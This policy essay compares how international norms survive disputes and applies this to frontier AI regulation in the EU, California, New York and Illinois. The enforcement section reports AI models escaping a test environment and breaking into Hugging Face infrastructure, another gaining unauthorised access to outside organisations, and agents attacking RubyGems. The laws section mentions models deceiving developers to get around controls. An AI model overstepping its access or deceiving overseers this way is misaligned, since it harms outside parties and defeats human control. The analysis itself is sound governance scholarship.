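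Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for the change. First, threats of American sanctions and direct action against whaling ships caused a backlash, and whaling became a matter of principle in countries where it no longer had much economic importance. Second, the commission had no body that could settle disputes. Changing its rules takes a three-quarters majority, which neither side could reach, so both recruited friendly governments as new members and the deadlock continued.

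Compliance with the whaling moratorium held up better than acceptance of it. Norway and Iceland together caught 516 minke whales in 2012, a small number by historical standards, and demand for whale meat was falling. Events since then fit the theory fairly well. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as scientific. Japan started a new research programme the following year. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, ended the Antarctic hunt and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium still stands, but it no longer covers Japan, the country that had worked hardest to appear to comply with it.

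The contrast may also be partly due to how the two norms are worded. The responsibility to protect is so loosely worded that a government that dislikes it can always say it doesn't apply to the case at hand. A catch limit of zero leaves much less room for that, so objectors have to attack the limit itself. A vague norm may therefore look robust because it requires so little.

### Evidence from six norms

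*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff, Lesch and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to six norms. Four are contemporary: the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, the ban on torture, and the International Criminal Court's duty to prosecute grave international crimes when states fail to do so themselves. The other two are historical and concern the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to raid enemy trade. The main finding, which matches the 2013 argument, is that norms tend to weaken when challengers contest the validity of their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute concerns their application and does not become permanent.

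In the four contemporary cases studied, whether a dispute turned to the norm's validity depended on how fairly the challengers thought the international institutions treated them. In the two historical cases, it depended on the challengers' relative power.

*Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares the International Criminal Court with the ban on torture to show the role of fairness. It draws on debates in international organisations, newspapers and diplomatic records. In 2008 the court's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case to protect peace efforts, as the court's statute allows. The Council only took note of the request. It later refused a similar request from Kenya, and a proposal to let the General Assembly decide such requests found no majority.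 African governments had at first asked for delays and clarifications, but more and more of them came to call the court a tool for hunting Africans. The African Union told its members not to cooperate in al-Bashir's arrest, and Burundi left the court in 2017.

By contrast, US officials argued before the UN's Committee against Torture in 2006 that American interrogation methods were lawful. The committee, which reviews every member state by the same procedure, heard their arguments and rejected the main ones. The United States questioned the committee's authority but kept taking part in the process, and by 2008 it had almost stopped making these arguments. Few other governments ever adopted them.

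Lesch and colleagues infer that challengers who get a hearing on equal terms are less likely to turn against the norm. The comparison is suggestive, but the cases also differed in other ways. American allies had criticised the interrogations, and some officials doubted that they worked. Kenya's leaders were themselves facing prosecution, which gave them another reason to attack the court. Lesch and colleagues say their argument needs further testing.

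Six cases can refute the claim that dispute always weakens a norm, since one norm that survives a serious dispute is enough. They also let researchers follow the order of events, as with the African requests that came before the threats to leave. But they can't show how likely a disputed norm is to survive, because researchers tend to choose famous disputes and miss norms that disappeared with little notice. It is also hard to tell from six cases whether dispute causes a norm to decline. A government that has already decided to abandon a norm has every reason to attack its validity, so the attack may be a symptom of the decline.

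Applying these findings to frontier AI requires a further inference, because the six norms mainly apply to states and were well established or at least formally agreed, whereas the AI safety norms are new and mostly concern companies. A few governments and firms also hold most of the power over frontier models, so the historical finding about challengers' power may be as relevant as the contemporary one about fairness.

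### Attacks on validity in disguise

People who want to get rid of a norm often avoid saying so. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memos on how to interrogate terrorism suspects. They accepted the ban on torture and discussed its wording in detail, but argued that pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the president's powers as commander-in-chief put him beyond the ban in any case. Under their reading, the ban would have remained in force while interrogators waterboarded prisoners. The argument reads like a dispute over application, but Lesch and colleagues treat it as an attack on validity because the treaty allows no exceptions, even in war or emergency.

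Observers can also easily mistake a narrow reading of a norm for an attack on its validity. Any narrow reading takes something away from the norm, so its supporters can accuse every critic of secretly wanting to destroy it. Lesch and colleagues avoid this mistake by first setting out a norm's core claims and then asking whether an objection denies one of them, for instance by exempting a whole group or by always putting some other goal first. This works well for torture, where the treaty states the core claims. AI safety norms have no agreed core. The four duties that CSIS found in every document it compared are a reasonable substitute, but an observer who starts from a more demanding version of the norm will count more objections as attacks on its validity.

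### A test for disputes over AI safety norms

Four questions follow from this research:

1. What is the norm? State it in one sentence before looking at the objection.
2. If everyone accepted the objection, would the norm still bind some real developer in a situation that is likely to arise? If it would, the dispute is about application. If not, it is about validity, whatever words the objector uses.
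3. Do the companies and governments concerned still call a breach a breach, and do most of those bound by the norm comply?
4. Can somebody settle the dispute, at least for now, after giving the objectors a fair hearing?

Under one norm, the law should require developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company that wanted to raise the law's compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would be disputing how to apply the norm, because the law would still cover the largest training runs. Regulators could examine what models between the two thresholds can do and then decide, and the rule would be clearer afterwards.

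If the company instead asked for 10³⁰, the law would cover nobody. A data centre performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that figure, and one a hundred times as powerful would need more than thirty. The same sentence would therefore be an attack on validity. A company could get a similar result more slowly by asking for an increase whenever one of its models came close to the limit, and the dispute would never settle.

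The claim that "government should not regulate models" contests the validity of the legal norm, because it would exempt every developer in every situation. Someone who makes this claim may still support the voluntary norm, holding that companies must keep the promises they made at Seoul and criticising any that don't. If they see nothing wrong when a company drops its safety framework, they contest the voluntary norm as well.

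## The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a legal duty to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Legislators stated the duty in a few broad phrases and left the detail to a code of practice, which a group of independent experts completed in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security is forty pages long, and much of it develops what companies had promised at Seoul. A company that declines to sign the Code can still do business in Europe, but it must show the regulator that it meets the duty some other way.

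### The duties in the AI Act

The Act calls a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market a provider. All providers must keep technical documentation and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" have four further duties under Article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

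A risk is systemic if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that others build on them. The Act counts a model as one of the most advanced if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models so far. The Bletchley governments had defined frontier models in a similar way.

A model that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. If the Commission agrees, it exempts the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 experts (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts*), can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert, which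 needs the support of a simple majority of the panel (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

CSIS reports that the negotiators took the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, 10²⁶, as a benchmark. The EU's threshold is lower, so many more models exceed it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

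### Three drafts and a final text

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* by HackerOne, a security company that commented on the drafts. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) names nine of the thirteen, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

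The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Between versions, participants commented and the experts revised the text. Working group members and plenary observers could comment on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March through a survey sent by the organisers. The experts also put a plain explanation of the draft online for anyone following the process.

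The text became more compact, going from sixteen safety commitments in March to ten in July. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as one of the main systemic risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. By March the experts had moved it to a list of further risks that companies might consider.

The final text requires every signatory to assess four risks. Three also appear in recent American bills: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, a signatory considers five broad categories and decides which risks its model poses on a systemic scale.

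CSIS is right that the EU's list adds manipulation and violations of rights to the American one. Every signatory must include manipulation among the risks it covers, but a company that finds no systemic risk to fundamental rights only has to describe to the regulator how it looked for one.

### What signatories have to do

Many of the Code's commitments repeat promises that companies made at Seoul, but add deadlines and oversight by a regulator. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Under the Code, a signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and review it at least once a year. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for anything its tests may have missed. It must also estimate when it will have a model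 that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

For each new model, the signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials see raw evidence as well as the company's summary. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to defend that decision to the AI Office, which can ask questions.

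Frameworks and evaluations must also be at least "state of the art", which the experts define as the forefront of research, beyond current best practice. As testing methods improve, the standard rises without anyone redrafting the Code.

The Code's publication requirement is weaker than the Seoul promise. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but they must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSIS counts publication among the duties common to every document it compared, but the Code requires it only under this condition.

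### The dispute over external evaluation

External evaluation, in which someone outside the company tests the model, was disputed during the drafting. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models but allows them to do it themselves. According to CSIS, the legislators valued outside testing but did not make it compulsory. The experts who drafted the Code wanted to go further, and their March draft included a separate commitment on independent outside assessors. The final Code puts the requirement in an appendix, and CSIS describes its scope as somewhat reduced.

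Industry objected that requiring outside testing went beyond the Act. This was a strong objection on the Act's wording, because the Code is supposed to explain how to meet existing duties. Bengio replied, as quoted by CSIS, that companies should not "grade their own homework". That is a good argument for outside testing, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in passing it, but it doesn't answer the legal objection.

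The AI Act already requires evaluation in line with the state of the art, which arguably includes outside testing. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, which may be harder than hiring an evaluator.

This was a dispute about application if the norm is that developers must evaluate their models, because industry accepted that and disputed only who should do the testing. If the norm is that an outsider must check the models, the dispute was about validity, because accepting industry's objection would have left the norm binding on no one in the EU. American legislators have had the same argument. California and New York made outside checks optional, while Illinois requires an annual audit.

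The final text requires outside evaluation of a model's systemic risks, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must pose no materially different danger. New flagship models will rarely qualify, since they are usually more capable than their predecessors.

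The other exception applies if a company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is the larger gap because an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, secure systems and financial independence from the company, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators for every release.

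The AI Office seems aware of the problem. It has published a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

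Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. This gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes would, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code. However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so officials could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

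A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act and must show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI accepted the safety norm even though it disliked other parts of the Code and the safety chapter is the longest and most demanding of the three.

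In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Zhipu, Naver, Samsung and G42, which had all made the Seoul commitments, were not on the list. The Act would still apply to any of them that put a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

### Incident deadlines

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which depend on the type of harm. The deadlines run from when a provider learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and they also apply when it has good reason to suspect this.

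| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

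The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after that. A company that monitors its models poorly will learn of incidents late and report them late, so signatories commit to looking for incidents, including in police reports, news stories and social media posts.

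### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU has loosened other parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Gao (高, 2026) gives these dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the amendments did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

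The frontier duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models on sale before the duties took effect, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Cornelißen explains that before issuing an order, officials usually hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding, so some negotiation continues during enforcement.

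A regulation that took effect on 10 August governs how officials get access to a model and how companies can respond to preliminary findings and see the case file before any fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). If Lesch and colleagues are right about fairness, this right to a hearing should make companies less likely to turn against the norm itself. But the office is small for the task. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

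The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received a request.

By then the AI Office had incidents to deal with. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians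 and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

A second OpenAI case was less clear. On 11 September researchers revealed that in May the company's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. That day, a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Another spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

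In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October.

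Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If that exemption covers everything a lab does before release, a model that breaks out during testing falls outside the Act. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

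The Code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is only a means of showing compliance with the Act. If the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, a company that breaks the Code at that stage may face no legal penalty. Industry's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act would then have practical consequences, and the EU's courts might have to settle it.

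This is still a dispute about application, because even on the lawyers' reading the duties bind every provider once its model is on the market. But that reading would greatly narrow the duties, since some of the worst accidents could happen before then, while a company is running the model internally.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises these questions along with an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories called on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations,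 which the EU has little capacity to check.

### Deliberation and negotiation in the drafting

The drafting was much more open than the preparation of the Seoul commitments. Independent experts controlled the text and published every version, so participants could see whether their objections had changed anything. Civil society groups and academics took part alongside companies. The drafters came closer to meeting Benhabib's condition about who is able to speak than her other conditions for a legitimate iteration.

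The official survey on the March draft went only to registered participants, who had until the end of the month to respond to a long technical document. That favours organisations with staff to spare. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, says that many of its recommendations are in the final Code, and the safety chapter does list such programmes among its security measures. Including them may well be a good idea, but an ordinary citizen had no comparable way to influence the text.

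The Commission's own description also makes the process sound more like a negotiation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a statement quoted by ASIS International that the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs." CSIS says that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on both the Code and the American bills, and that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

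On this evidence, the Code came mostly from negotiation among experts and companies, with some deliberation. The outcome on external evaluation looks like a bargain in which the Code kept the principle but companies won exceptions for cases where it would be impractical. The Code's democratic authority comes mainly from the Act, which elected representatives debated and passed. That authority is weakest where the Code goes beyond the Act, as it arguably does on external evaluation and on models still in development.

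Those who lost out in the drafting also have few ways to reopen the Code. In September 2026, the Commission's page on the Code listed no revised version. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently, so the companies it binds will do much of the interpreting. Civil society groups have seats on the Act's Advisory Forum, which elected one of its two chairs from among them in November, but the forum only gives advice. Members of the public can now complain to the AI Office if they suspect a breach, which the Seoul commitments did not allow.

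## California, New York and Illinois

Unlike EU legislators, who stated a broad duty and left experts to work out the details, state legislators in the United States have tried to write the whole norm into statute, so they have had to vote on each part of it. Their first attempt, California's 2024 bill SB 1047, went further than the companies' promises at Seoul, and the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but none directly forbids them to release a model that is too dangerous. The companies had promised at Seoul to hold such models back, and SB 1047 would have banned their release.

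### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and legislators approved its final version in late August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, its name for a safety framework. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and show the full text to the state's attorney general on request.

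The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. A company that let anyone download its model would not have had to stop copies on other people's machines.

The strictest rule would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The Seoul companies had kept the judgement about acceptable risk for themselves, but under SB 1047 a judge or jury could have decided what was unreasonable.

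The company's protocol would have been evidence in such a case. To judge whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models. If one company improved its precautions, its competitors would have had a legal reason to match them.

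From 2026, every developer would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Firms that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

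### The argument and the veto

An early version of the bill passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1. In the lower house, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for legislators in *SB 1047* (2024). The analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from manipulation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Scott Wiener argued that legislators usually wait for a technology to do harm before they act. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

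OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes it as imposing a form of liability on developers, which was what worried many of them. A general model has millions of users, and a developer can't foresee everything they will do with it. The bill partly addressed this worry by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms that came from information already available to the public, but companies still couldn't be sure what a court would later consider reasonable. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber (2024)) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical", but said this bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's lead in AI.

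Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He had two main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
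- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would face strict rules even when it did basic tasks.

He also wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first objection is reasonable, since compute is an imperfect measure of danger. The second would suit a law on discrimination in hiring or lending better than one on catastrophes, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant.

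Newsom disputed how the norm should apply, but he accepted that frontier developers should have binding duties. He also rejected the view that California should not regulate matters of national security. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. His veto therefore left the bill's supporters a clear way to try again.

### The expert report and SB 53

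On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

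The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended more disclosure by developers, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It described compute thresholds, the issue that had troubled Newsom, as useful but best combined with other measures. It did not take a side on particular bills.

Scott Wiener had meanwhile introduced a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law has no start date in its text, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule. The statute's 2027 dates are deadlines for the state's first official reports.

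Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, protect unreleased model weights and decide whether to deploy a model.

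The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. California's law is clearer on internal use than the EU's AI Act, which may not apply to a model before it goes on the market.

Legislators kept the published framework, incident reporting and whistleblower protections from SB 1047. They dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown capability, the annual audit, the checks on customers of computing clusters and the action for damages.

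SB 53, usually called a transparency law, also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can now enforce that promise. The company can still change the promise, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. The public may therefore learn of a weaker framework after the company has acted on it.

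### Why the second bill passed

Newsom's published objections don't explain why he signed SB 53. The law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶, takes no more account of where a model is deployed, and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. If a law that covers only the largest models gives a false sense of security, SB 53 does too. In their findings, the legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

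The lighter burden on developers is a better explanation. By 2025 the leading companies were already publishing frameworks, and the legislators cited this as "an industry best practice" that some developers followed poorly. A law that made everyone do the same required little more of the leaders and stopped competitors from doing less. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The penalties were also small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full duties, whereas the EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover.

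The expert report probably also helped, because it gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for and support from people who had disliked the first bill. But it can't explain the whole outcome, since its leaders favoured independent risk assessment, which the law doesn't require.

The two bills had the same author, governor and compute threshold and were only a year apart, which makes the comparison unusually close. But company practice, expert advice and the content of the bill all changed between them, so the comparison supports, but does not prove, the view that SB 1047 failed because of its liability provisions and release ban.

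Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislators had already passed a bill closer to SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in March 2025. The first draft required an annual independent audit and protected employees who disclosed dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June.

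The version that the New York State Senate passed prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047 would have allowed for a model costing $100 million to train.

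The June bill also addressed part of Newsom's complaint about smaller models. Developers can reproduce much of a large model's ability with far less computing by training a small model on the large one's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. The bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

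The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced nearly all of the June text with a version of SB 53. They removed the release ban and the rule on distilled models, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul had a point about specificity, since "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a $30 million penalty. Legislators could have defined the phrase instead of deleting the ban.

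New York's law differs from California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, this office will receive the developers' reports, a role the June bill gave to the attorney general.

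The office can also make rules, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. New York's law may therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois legislators started from the Californian text and restored the audit requirement. The state's House of Representatives passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

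Illinois's law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in two steps. From 1 January 2027, developers must report incidents, protect whistleblowers and provide a disclosure statement like New York's. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the three laws that passed, including New York's amendments.

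| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer size | No separate test | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
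| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
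| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the Act | Employees who work on critical safety risks; any employee who reports a violation of the Act |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent danger; also damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

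Outside estimates differ on how many models exceed 10²⁶ operations, partly because companies rarely publish how many they used in training. The three laws also count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 1047 and New York's June bill covered any case in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the three current laws, a loss of control or a theft of model weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

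The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how narrow California's reporting requirement is. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the law would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way described. An American regulator may therefore never hear about near misses that would help it prevent something worse. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days of any serious cybersecurity breach.

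### Outside auditors and evaluators

Third-party evaluation has been the least stable part of the norm. At Seoul, companies promised only to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". SB 1047 would have required an annual audit. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 also required one, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The final law instead requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties and to state, for each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that none were involved. New York's amended law has almost the same wording.

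New York's March draft included an audit requirement, but it was gone by the time legislators passed the bill in June. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says instead that New York first passed the requirement and then quietly removed it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. It also reports that the technology industry lobbied fiercely against the Illinois audit requirement, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying.

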